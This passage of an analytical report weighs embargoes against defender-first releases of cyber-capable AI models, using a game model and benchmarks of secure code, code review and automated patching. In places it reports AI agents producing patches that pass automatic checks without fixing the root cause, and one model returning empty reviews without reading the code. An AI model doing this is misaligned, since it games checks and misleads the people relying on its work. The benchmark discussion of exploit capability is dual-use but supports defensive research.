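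The exact length deserves little weight. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 12 weeks, and real defenders may face thousands of flaws at once. Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos Preview lies between the one-flaw and two-flaw windows. The best window also depends on the delay cost, for which the authors had no data. They tried a range of values and chose 0.05 units of damage per week from those that make the best window neither zero nor the maximum. If the delay cost were zero, it would be best never to let attackers have the model, and if it were high enough, immediate public release would be best. The formula also counts only the laboratory's own cost, which may differ from what the rest of society loses while the model is unavailable.

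The paper tests this result with 150 random sets of rates for each step from one model to the next, using the disagreement among its invented experts as the measure of uncertainty. Defender-first release was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. The share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the median window was 12 weeks and attacks fell by 23% on average compared with public release.

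This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all five experts are the same language model playing different roles. If GPT-5.1 overrates models' ability to build exploits, every expert probably does too, and their disagreement won't reveal the error. The game's weekly rounds are also a problem, because the paper cites evidence that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours, while an attacker with Mythos Preview in the game takes more than three weeks on average and never less than one. The defender in the game can also see how far attackers have got, which real defenders can't. The paper argues that this last simplification doesn't affect the choice of policy, since the protection comes from the better model.

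### Defenders who adopt late

The game has a single defender, who starts using the new model as soon as the laboratory allows it. The paper leaves differences between defenders to future work, but a simple extension shows how much they matter. Suppose defenders need L weeks to put a model to use, and attackers need none. After an immediate public release, only attackers are using the new model for the first L weeks. If L is longer than about 13 weeks, the typical patch ships before defenders can use the new model. Expected harm is then close to the 10.4 in the "attackers only" row, compared with 7.4 under an embargo.

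Slow adoption therefore strengthens the case for an embargo over immediate public release, but only while the embargo lasts. When it ends, attackers switch to the model at once, while defenders still need L weeks unless they have prepared, so the embargo merely shifts the whole take-up curve later. A defender-first release lets defenders use those L weeks to adopt the model before attackers get access. The table assumes a delay of 17 weeks, roughly the length of the Mythos Preview hold, and defenders who need 26 weeks.

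| Policy | Attackers start | Defenders start | Who has the better model, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate public release | Week 0 | Week 26 | Attackers, 26 weeks |
| 17-week embargo, then public release | Week 17 | Week 43 | Attackers, 26 weeks |
| 17-week defender-first release | Week 17 | Week 26 | Attackers, 9 weeks |
| 35-week defender-first release | Week 35 | Week 26 | Defenders, 9 weeks |

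If the window of W weeks is shorter than L, defenders never get ahead, so they get none of the protection that defender-first release provides in the game. The window still shortens the attackers' lead from L weeks to L − W. For a hospital that needs a year to adopt a model, a 17-week window would leave attackers ahead for 35 weeks.

Which organisation's L matters depends on where the flaw is. If it is in a web browser, the browser's maker has to adopt the model, and users only have to install an update. A few software makers that adopt the model quickly can therefore protect millions of people who never buy a coding model. The hospital's own delay matters for flaws in the programs it wrote and in how it set up its network.

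### Attackers who already have a substitute, and leaks

In the game, attackers cannot get the new abilities until the laboratory releases the model. If they already have an equal substitute, an embargo produces the "attackers only" row, with an expected harm of 10.4. Releasing the model to defenders who adopt it at once would reduce this to 7.6, whether or not the public also got the model.

When defenders are quick, the embargo does only slightly less harm than public release, so even a modest chance that attackers have a substitute reverses its advantage. On the figures above, public release does less harm if the chance that attackers already have an equal model is 7% or higher. When defenders are very slow, public release leads to a harm of about 10.4 whether or not attackers have a substitute, and the embargo does no worse even if they certainly have one. Both results apply only to flaws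 whose outcome is decided during the embargo, and both depend on uncertain rates. They suggest that defenders' speed and attackers' alternatives matter more to the choice between these two policies than the model's power.

If all defenders adopt the model at once, the risk that a partner leaks it during a defender-first release hardly matters. Even if it leaked on the first day, both sides would have the new model and the harm would be 7.6, so an embargo would be the better choice only if the chance of such a leak exceeded about 90%.

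The result changes if only some defenders are quick. Suppose the partners who start at once are responsible for 10% of the flaws, and everyone else takes longer than the window to adopt the model. Early access then reduces harm on that 10%, while a leak exposes the other 90% to attackers with a better model. An 8% chance of a leak on the first day would be enough to cancel the benefit. If the partners are responsible for half of the flaws, it would take a 42% chance. A laboratory should therefore prefer partners whose software many others depend on, and should be wary of adding partners who won't use the model soon.

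None of this favours an embargo in ordinary circumstances, provided the laboratory can find quick and trustworthy defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It proposes three levels of restriction for models with cyber abilities, and even the strictest, "deny by default", keeps access open for selected defenders. An embargo makes more sense when the model itself can't be trusted, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

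### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can also use a delay for work that doesn't require the model. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the staff of power and water companies, build new defensive tools and plan for recovery after a large attack. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by slowing the capability's spread for a while, which an embargo or a defender-first release might do. She also suggests forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can begin sooner.

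Toner argues against trying to withhold dangerous capabilities indefinitely. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Ability that once required a world-class computing cluster is often achievable on a good gaming computer within a couple of years. An attacker who wants to break into a power grid needs a certain level of ability, not necessarily the best available at the time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

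The buffer supports some kind of delay, but not an embargo in particular. A defender-first period of the same length gives everyone else the same time to prepare, and it lets some defenders build their tools with the actual model. An embargo is better only if it delays attackers longer, for example by avoiding leaks.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, leaving almost no warning. Infrastructure companies may also prove very hard to reform. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restricted access also makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether a model is as powerful as its developer claims, and so whether the restriction is justified.

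Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months, or 35 weeks, behind the leading ones. In the worked example, a defender with Mythos Preview needs 10 weeks on average to ship a patch, and installation takes another nine. A defender who has access from the start therefore has about 16 weeks to adopt the model. Many hospitals, utilities and port authorities would probably miss that deadline, since they have few security staff and a lot of old equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest giving priority to cloud companies and outside security providers, which could add the model to services that these organisations already use.

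## Tests of whether stronger models write safer code

When a hospital gets a new coding model through its cloud company, its new software becomes safer only to the extent that the model writes safer code than the old one. The difference in safety can be small even if both models write a lot of vulnerable software. The main evidence on its size comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

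### How a test works

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) made 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They took a program with a known flaw, removed the code around the flaw, and had a model write the missing part from a description that doesn't mention security. Each vulnerability gives three tasks, in which the model writes a function, a whole file, or a section of the program averaging 4,120 lines.

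In one task, the missing file imports data from an archive that a user uploads. Kimi K3 wrote a 207-line version that passed all 14 functional tests, which check that the feature works, but failed all four security tests, which attack the running program. Its code read the data with a tool that lets an uploaded file choose which internal objects the program creates, so an attacker can have the program create dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the tool and passed both sets of tests.

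Some benchmarks replace the attack with static analysis, in which a scanner looks for suspicious patterns without running the code. This takes less effort but is much less reliable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a single-author preprint that combines a review of 628 studies with new experiments, cites a re-evaluation in which static analysis overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. The preprint also compares 29 techniques for making code more secure with picking the best of about four attempts. Of the 29, 23 produced fewer scanner warnings, but only six produced more programs that both worked and passed the security tests.

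Attack tests can also be flawed. Wu and colleagues found that some tests they had inherited only inspected the program's text, so a model could pass by adding the right comments. They rewrote these tests to run real attacks. Even a good attack test covers only the flaw it targets, so a program that passes may contain others.

A program that does nothing passes every security test, because there is nothing to attack. Benchmarks therefore count the tasks on which a model passes both sets of tests:

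Correct-and-secure rate = tasks that pass both the functional and the security tests ÷ all tasks

This rate can rise because more of the code works or because more of the working code is secure. A second measure separates the two:

Secure share of working code = correct-and-secure rate ÷ functional pass rate

The second measure matters more for the number of flaws in use, since code that doesn't work rarely ships.

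### Benchmarks on which security rises

Kadam tested thirteen models that were current in October 2026. CWEval's tasks are about ten lines each. Each of the 392 tasks in *BaxBench* (2025) requires writing the server side of a web application. The table lists the models' correct-and-secure rates on both benchmarks alongside their scores on recent programming contests, which measure general coding ability.

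| Models | Programming contests | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon) | 67–70% | 73–75% | 56–59% |
| Seven leading open-weight models | 41–62% | 57–69% | 40–52% |
| Three smaller open-weight models | 22–28% | 45–49% | 26–33% |

Across the thirteen models, the correlation between contest scores and secure code was 0.95 on CWEval and 0.97 on BaxBench, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Security also seems to have risen over time. BaxBench tested eleven models when it appeared in February 2025, and even the leading ones rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. The closed models in the table do so more than half the time.

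Some of this improvement comes from more of the code working. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that many systems couldn't produce a running application on BaxBench, so there was nothing to test for security. But Kadam also counted security warnings per thousand lines of code, and these fell almost as steadily as contest scores rose. An increase in working programs can't explain that drop, although the count relies on static analysis.

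The correlation covers models ranging from small ones that fit on modest hardware to the best commercial ones. An embargo usually forces users to switch between models that are much closer in ability. The three closed models are within 2.4 points of each other on both benchmarks, so a company that lost access to one could switch to another with little effect on the security of its code. The best open-weight model trails the best closed model by about six points on BaxBench and about five on CWEval. These gaps would be larger if the withheld model were well ahead of all thirteen models.

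Repeated attempts can make up some of the difference. Kadam had models write four versions of each BaxBench program and used a scanner to help choose one. This raised the correct-and-secure rate by about seven points for the smaller open-weight models, but by only two for Opus 5.5, a gain within the margin of error. A company using a leading open-weight model might expect a gain somewhere between the two.

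### Benchmarks on which it doesn't

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) created SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for large Python projects. They tested two successive Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in three agent frameworks (programs that let a model read files, run commands and revise its work). The last two columns are calculated from their published rates.

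| Framework | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 11.8% | 36% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 35% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 8.1% | 11.8% | 41% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5% | 10.8% | 39.7% | 21% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 29% |
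| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro | 34.9% | 6.5% | 28.4% | 19% |

The newer model has a higher correct-and-secure rate in every framework, but the secure share of its working code is about the same as the older model's in one and much lower in the other two. This may be partly because Gemini 3 Pro completes harder tasks, which may also be harder to secure. Zhao and colleagues checked this by counting only tasks that all the models they tested completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was secure on 30.4% of these and Gemini 3 Pro's on 21.4%, although the newer model did better in SWE-agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed at most 37 tasks in any framework, so these percentages are based on very few tasks.

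Kadam's newer results on SusVibes are only slightly more encouraging. The leading closed and open-weight models of October 2026 had functional pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points higher than their security pass rates, so about four requests in ten still produce code that works but is vulnerable. The gap was 45 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, which completed the most tasks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

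On the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 had the highest correct-and-secure rate of six leading models, at 25.1%. Kimi K3 had the lowest, at 16.4%, even though it completed about 90% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro completed 73.6% but had a slightly higher correct-and-secure rate, at 18.0%. Among models of roughly the same generation, then, better coders don't always write safer code. *HardSecBench* (2026), which tests code for designing computer chips and other hardware, also found only a weak correlation between coding ability and security. In its tests, extra attempts mostly produced more working designs with the same security weaknesses.

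The type of flaw explains some of the disagreement between benchmarks. The six models avoided memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, in 34% of attempts, but avoided exposing private information in less than 1%. A good programmer routinely checks the length of a list, but deciding which data a web page may reveal requires knowing who will use it. Better general coding ability probably helps more with memory errors, so a benchmark that includes many of them will show more progress.

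Veracode, which sells tools for finding software flaws, reports almost no progress. Its 2025 test covered more than 100 models on 80 tasks, and Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports a vulnerability in 45% of cases. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average pass rate has since risen from 55% to 56%.

This average is a poor guide to what defenders lose under an embargo. An embargo withholds one of the strongest models, and the strongest in Veracode's 2026 test, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of tasks, while six of the eleven new models passed between 50% and 53%. The test also covers only four categories of vulnerability. Models pass 87% of the tasks on encryption methods and 83% of those on SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database request, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting and 12% of those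 on log injection. If the categories count equally, perfect scores in the first two would raise the average by only 7.5 points.

The averages in Veracode's summary are also inconsistent. Large models average 53% and medium and small ones 51%, yet the overall average is 56%. An overall average can't be higher than the average of every group in it, so the figures presumably cover different sets of models. Veracode also has an interest in finding that AI code needs checking. Its finding that leading models still write many vulnerabilities agrees with the academic benchmarks, but its claim that security has stalled is less certain.

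### Asking for secure code

Most of these tests measure what a model does when the prompt doesn't ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated theirs with an added sentence asking the model to make its code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Correct and secure, no reminder | Correct and secure, with reminder | Works but is vulnerable, no reminder | Works but is vulnerable, with reminder |
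|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 65.8% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 55.6% | 51.3% |

For three of the four models, the sentence added 15.6 to 21.5 points. Without it, the best and worst of all six models differed by only 8.7 points. A team waiting for a withheld model could therefore improve its code more by changing its instructions today than by switching from the worst of these models to the best.

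The reminder also makes the choice of model matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol is 6.7 points ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro without the reminder and 27.1 points ahead with it. If a withheld model responds well to security instructions, teams that give such instructions lose more from an embargo than teams that don't.

Patir and colleagues offer a likely reason why reminders work. The models they tested scored far above chance on 6,382 questions about the rules of secure programming but often failed to apply those rules when writing code. A reminder may prompt models to use what they already know. It doesn't help with everything, since models in the repeated test still almost never protected private information properly.

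Earlier models gained less from being told about security. Zhao and colleagues already included a general security reminder in their main test. When they also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid, its correct-and-secure rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the model had to pick the likely flaws from a list, the rate reached 14.5%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 57% to 50%. *SecPI* (2026) reports that security instructions also lowered scores on ordinary programming problems, by 4.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 6.2% for o3.

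In the test by Wu and colleagues, the reminder changed the functional pass rate by between −3.2 and +2.5 points. Newer models may be better at adding security without breaking the program, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

### People and real projects

Benchmarks leave out the programmer, who may catch a flaw or add one. Kadam summarises a controlled experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023) in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. This overconfidence could make it hard to benefit from a reminder, because someone who trusts the code has little reason to ask for a safer version.

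The experiment doesn't measure what defenders lose when a new model is delayed, because programmers keep their existing assistant in the meantime. A closer test would be to randomly give programmers either the old model or the new one and then attack the code they write. The experiment also predates all the models compared above.

It is also unclear whether AI code is worse than the human code it replaces. In another study Kadam describes, Asare and colleagues gave an early version of GitHub Copilot situations in which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the vulnerable code more often than it wrote the corrected version, but less consistently than a human programmer would. SusVibes can't settle the question because it includes only tasks for which people had written vulnerable code, which makes human programmers look worse than they are.

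Evidence from real projects is mostly about general code quality. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up a lot, but only temporarily, while static-analysis warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher. Liu and colleagues traced such warnings to AI-written changes in thousands of GitHub projects. Most were about untidy code, and a substantial share of the problems remained in the latest version. Such warnings may point to future vulnerabilities, but few are vulnerabilities themselves, and neither study shows whether a newer model would have done better.

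### More code can mean more flaws

A model can make each program safer and still leave more vulnerable programs in use, because it also writes more of them:

Vulnerable programs = working programs × share of them that are vulnerable

For example, in Wu and colleagues' tests without the reminder, DeepSeek V4-Pro completed 331 of the 450 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 401. A smaller share of GPT-5.6 Sol's completed programs were vulnerable, 72% compared with 76%. But because it completed more tasks, it produced more vulnerable programs, 290 compared with 250.

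With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 186 vulnerable programs and DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote 231. The stronger model then produced more working software and fewer flaws. Whether a better model reduces the number of flaws may therefore depend on whether its users or supplier include a security instruction by default.

These examples assume that both models receive the same number of requests, but people may ask a better model for more code. The failure rate in Veracode's tests fell from 45% to 44%, so generating 2.3% more code would cancel the improvement. Someone who moved from a model that fails half of Veracode's tasks to GPT-5.5, which fails 32%, could generate 56% more code without ending up with more flaws. Veracode says AI writes roughly half of all new code at organisations that have adopted it, so changes in volume could easily matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

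The number of flaws the extra code adds also depends on what it replaces. If a model writes a feature that a person would otherwise have written, the flaws that person would have introduced have to be subtracted from the model's. All of the flaws are additional if nobody would have written the feature.

### From a benchmark score to the cost of a delay

If adoption is gradual and rivals catch up after six months, each organisation loses 0.39 user-months to a six-week delay, as calculated earlier. An organisation that makes 100 requests a month like those in SusVibes would therefore make 39 requests with the older model instead of the newer one. If the two models differ as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the organisation would lose 1 to 3 secure features. It would also avoid 5 to 11 vulnerable features, as long as nobody writes them some other way.

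On these figures, the delay might even reduce the number of flaws, but mainly because the older model fails at more of the work. Programmers would probably finish some of the missing features by hand, and an organisation that needs those features wouldn't consider their absence a security improvement.

The result is different for a team that asks for secure code. Suppose the withheld model performs like GPT-5.6 Sol with the reminder, and the team has to use one of the other three models Wu and colleagues tested. Over 39 requests, the team would get 3 to 11 fewer secure programs and 4 to 5 more vulnerable ones with DeepSeek V4-Pro or Qwen3.8-Max, or about 3 more with GLM-5.3. These are competing models, not successive versions of one model, but an embargo often leaves defenders choosing among a withheld model's competitors.

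A defender who can use several models loses less when one is withheld. Fable 5 wrote correct and secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, and at least one of the other five models did the same for 94 of those. Without Fable 5, someone with access to the other five would lose secure solutions to only the remaining 19 tasks, about 4% of the benchmark, but would still need a way to tell which model's version was secure. Fable 5's score was lower than it might have been because Anthropic's safety filters rejected some of its attempts.

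All these figures probably overstate how many flaws are at stake in an ordinary month, because every task comes from a place where a real program had a vulnerability, and most code carries less risk. The benchmarks support an estimate that security improves by a few percentage points from one strong model to the next, and by more for users who ask for secure code. They don't measure how many of the flaws an attacker would find or how much damage each would do, so they can't be used to convert a six-week delay into a number of break-ins. They also measure only the first draft of the code, before anyone has used a model to review it.

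## Tests of AI code review and automatic patching

Flaws in a first draft of code do little harm if somebody catches them before release. A stronger model improves code review if it reports more real flaws than the reviewers' current model or wastes less of their time.

The detection rate is the share of real flaws that a model reports. The false-positive rate is the share of sound code in which it reports a flaw that isn't there. Because people have to check the reports, the cost of a finding depends on both:

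Reviewer's time per real flaw = time per report × number of reports ÷ number of real flaws among them

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) also counts duplicates separately. A duplicate describes a real flaw, but somebody still has to read it.

### Finding flaws that a company has already fixed

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, measured how often LLMs detected real security flaws from Airbnb, their employer. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had reported the flaws, and Airbnb had since repaired them. In one test, a model reviewed the proposed code change that had introduced a flaw. In the other, it searched the program as it stood just before the repair. Nobody told the model what to look for or that a flaw existed. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the model's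 report would have largely removed the flaw.

| Model | Found in proposed changes (40 flaws) | 95% confidence interval | Found in existing code (49 flaws) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 38–67% | 61% | 47–74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 20–48% | 71% | 58–82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% | 9–32% | 37% | 25–51% |

With so few flaws, many of these differences could be due to chance. Of the seven comparisons tested, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on proposed changes remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged its own reports, which may have helped it. Still, the table is poor evidence that a more powerful model is a better reviewer, since Sonnet found nearly twice as many flaws as Opus in both tests, even though Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models.

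The instructions seem to explain much of this. For proposed changes, Airbnb tells the model to prefer missing a theoretical issue to raising a false alarm. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. When any of the three models missed the flaw in a change, it usually reported nothing. For existing code, the instructions require a step-by-step audit, and the models read and searched about two to three times as much.

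A company waiting for a withheld model could therefore find more flaws by changing the instructions it gives an available model, but probably with more false alarms. The Airbnb test measures only detection, so it can't show how many more. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in existing code, it reported five other problems on average. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think these could be real, but the test could not verify them.

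### What false alarms cost a small team

Suppose a team receives 410 code changes a month, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that detects half of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of the others produces 5 correct reports and 40 false ones. If each report takes two hours to check, the team needs 90 hours to check them all, or 18 hours per real flaw. A team with only 40 hours can check 20 of the 45 reports and finds about two of the ten flaws.

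| Model | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Hours per real flaw | Real flaws found in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5 | 40 | 18.0 | 2.2 |
| Detection rate rises to 60% | 6 | 40 | 15.3 | 2.6 |
| False-positive rate falls to 5% | 5 | 20 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Better detection barely helps this team, because the extra real flaw is mixed in with 40 false ones. Halving the false positives nearly doubles the number of real flaws the team finds. Each organisation loses 0.39 user-months in the six-week delay from the earlier example, so this team would miss 0.15 flaws if the withheld model had the better detection rate and 0.7 if it had the lower false-positive rate.

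A single score can hide the difference. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) subtracts the false-positive rate from the detection rate. By this measure, the model in the second row scores 50 and the model in the third row scores 45, although the team finds more flaws with the third-row model. The models in that study ran on a local server and included the older Qwen2.5. They had very low accuracy and raised many false alarms. A company that can use only small models on its own machines may have a poor substitute for a withheld code-review model.

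Models can also sort the alarms that conventional scanners raise. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at one company, found that the best method classified 93% to 94% of alarms correctly and took much less time than manual review. The method's recall stayed below the 90% that companies expect, so the study recommends keeping some manual review. Accuracy was similar with different underlying models, which suggests that losing one of them would have little effect on this task.

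A working exploit is the fastest way to tell a real flaw from a false alarm, because a false alarm can't be exploited. If the model in the first row could write exploits for four of the five real flaws it found, and each took half an hour to run, the team would confirm those four in two hours. The team would lose this check if the public release blocked exploit requests.

### How to tell whether a patch works

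Automatic graders test a patch much as maintainers do, by rerunning the original exploit and then running the program's existing tests. *ExploreRepair* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it stops the exploit and "successful" if it also passes the tests. It uses PatchEval, a benchmark of 230 known flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go programs. Only 176 of these flaws have both an exploit and tests.

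An expert can go further and check whether the patch removes the cause of the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby's compiler has to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in one check, the compiler left certain sets of 15 values unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated a plain value as the address of a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

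The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check where mruby crashed, which stopped it if the value wasn't a list. This blocked the known exploit, but the wrong number still caused a crash when a program changed part of an array instead of part of a string. If the first value was a list, mruby silently treated it as the complete set and produced a wrong answer.

A patch can pass every automatic check while attackers can still reach the flaw by another route (*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, 2026). Expert review catches such mistakes but is slow.

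### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to find out whether software could discover and patch flaws without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked alone for about 143 hours on real C and Java programs. Most of the 63 scored flaws were new ones the organisers had written, so no model could have seen the answers to those in training. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered the flaw earned up to two.

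Together, the teams found 54 of 63 flaws and patched 43, which DARPA reports as 86% and 68%. Its announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it must be a share of all 63, since 43 out of 54 is 80%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known flaws instead, which lowers the results to 77% and 61%. Each successful task cost about $152 on average.

The teams' ranking depended more on whether their systems kept running than on their models. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably brought down two of the leading systems.

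Zhang, Park and colleagues therefore ran their own test under ideal conditions. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an input that triggered each flaw and asked for a patch. In 53 cases the patch passed every automatic check, but experts then rejected 20 of these patches (38%).

Some of the rejected patches capped the number of repetitions in an endless loop without fixing the reason it never ended. One for an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program would slowly use more and more of it. The existing tests didn't cover any of these problems.

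The competition's more accurate systems got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. Before submitting a patch, these systems tended to try several triggering inputs, search the patched program for new crashes, or have a model criticise the patch. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own account, reports that the team's patches for 42 flaws passed its internal tests but only 31 were correct, an error rate of 26%.

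The experts spent one person-week checking Claude Code's work, or about 45 minutes on each of the 53 cases. The model accounted for about $120 of the cost.

### Newer patching tests

By September 2026, the older way of grading patches, which checks each one against a single exploit, was close to useless for comparing the best models. SEC-bench uses this method on 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex agent, passed 97.3% of its tasks. Across all the agents they tested there, about 25% of patches closely resembled the developers' published ones, which suggests that the models had memorised some answers.

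Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to avoid both problems. They moved 213 old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and altered the surrounding code. The benchmark tests each patch against several exploits and compares the program's output with that of a correctly repaired version. The three best agents stopped the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks and all the exploits in 75% to 82%, but they also preserved the program's behaviour in only about half. The success rate is probably higher for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes.

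Experts examined 51 plausible patches from the patching tool *CodeMechanic* (2026) and judged only 17 equivalent to the developers' own. In *P2Patch* (2026), four models each attacked their own patches for 101 real flaws. Each patch had already blocked the original exploit, but the models got around the patch in 31% to 47% of runs, depending on the model. They could then improve the patch and attack it again. Attacking a patch can be a useful way to test it, so a classifier that blocks models from writing attacks may leave defenders with weaker patches.

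Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues published the most recent comparison, *CWE-bench*, in November 2026. They planted flaws in open-source programs and told each model what the program was for and whom the program should distrust, but not what the flaw was. To pass, a model had to find and repair every place where the flaw occurred without breaking existing features. Eleven models made four attempts at each of 250 tasks.

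| Model | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in four | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

If Anthropic alone had withheld Opus 5.5, defenders with access to Muse Wonder would have lost one percentage point. If all four leading models had been unavailable, defenders would have had to use the open-weight DeepSeek model and would have lost 9.5 points. With a six-week delay, a team that attempts 100 such repairs a month would make about 0.4 fewer correct repairs in the first case and 3.7 fewer in the second. The loss would be larger if the withheld model were well ahead of all eleven.

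Four attempts with DeepSeek cost about 16 cents and produce at least one correct repair more often than a single attempt with Opus 5.5. But a real team would have difficulty knowing which of the four to use, because it has only its own tests and reviewers, not the benchmark's hidden grader.

Using several models also helps, because they succeed on different tasks. Opus 5.5 repaired 33 programs that GPT-6 Astra never repaired, and Astra repaired 17 that Opus never did. Some of Astra's failures may be blocked requests, which the benchmark counts as failed attempts.

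### Exploitation and repair on the same flaws

The case for an embargo is stronger if each new model improves exploitation more than repair. In *ExploitBench* (2026), the restricted Mythos Preview reached the highest level of exploitation on 18 of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while public models did so on one. Attackers would clearly have gained from that model, but a test of exploitation alone doesn't show how much better it was at repairing the same flaws.

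Comparing scores from different benchmarks is also unreliable. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known flaw, given a description of the flaw. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of published results, lists a CyberGym score of 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model's 97.3% on SEC-bench doesn't show that it is better at repairing flaws than at triggering them, because SEC-bench uses different flaws and a lenient grader.

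*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested models on exploiting and patching the same 40 flaws, for which software companies had paid rewards. The models got a description of the flaw and up to three attempts at each task. One flaw let any user of a web service delete another user's project. To exploit it, a model had to log in as one user and delete the other's project. The patch added a single check that the project belonged to the user's organisation.

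| Agent and model | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Researchers' own agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60% at most |

The larger o3 exploited six more flaws than o4-mini but did not patch more. This fits the view that a stronger model helps attackers more than defenders, although both models patched so many flaws that there was little room for a difference. The comparison is also within one generation of models.

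The software around the model mattered more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched at least 27.5 percentage points more of the flaws when it ran in Claude Code than when it ran in the researchers' agent, but it exploited 10 points fewer. Claude Code has tools for editing programs, while the researchers' agent typed commands directly into a system set up for security testing. Defenders may therefore gain as much from better tools for an existing model as from a new model.

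Patching scores highest in most rows of the table, but BountyBench's grader tested each patch against only one exploit. On PatchBench, testing against a single exploit overstated success by a factor of 1.83 on average. Dividing by that factor would lower a 90% patching score to about 49%, almost level with o3's exploit score. The true correction is probably smaller, since BountyBench also checks that the program still works.

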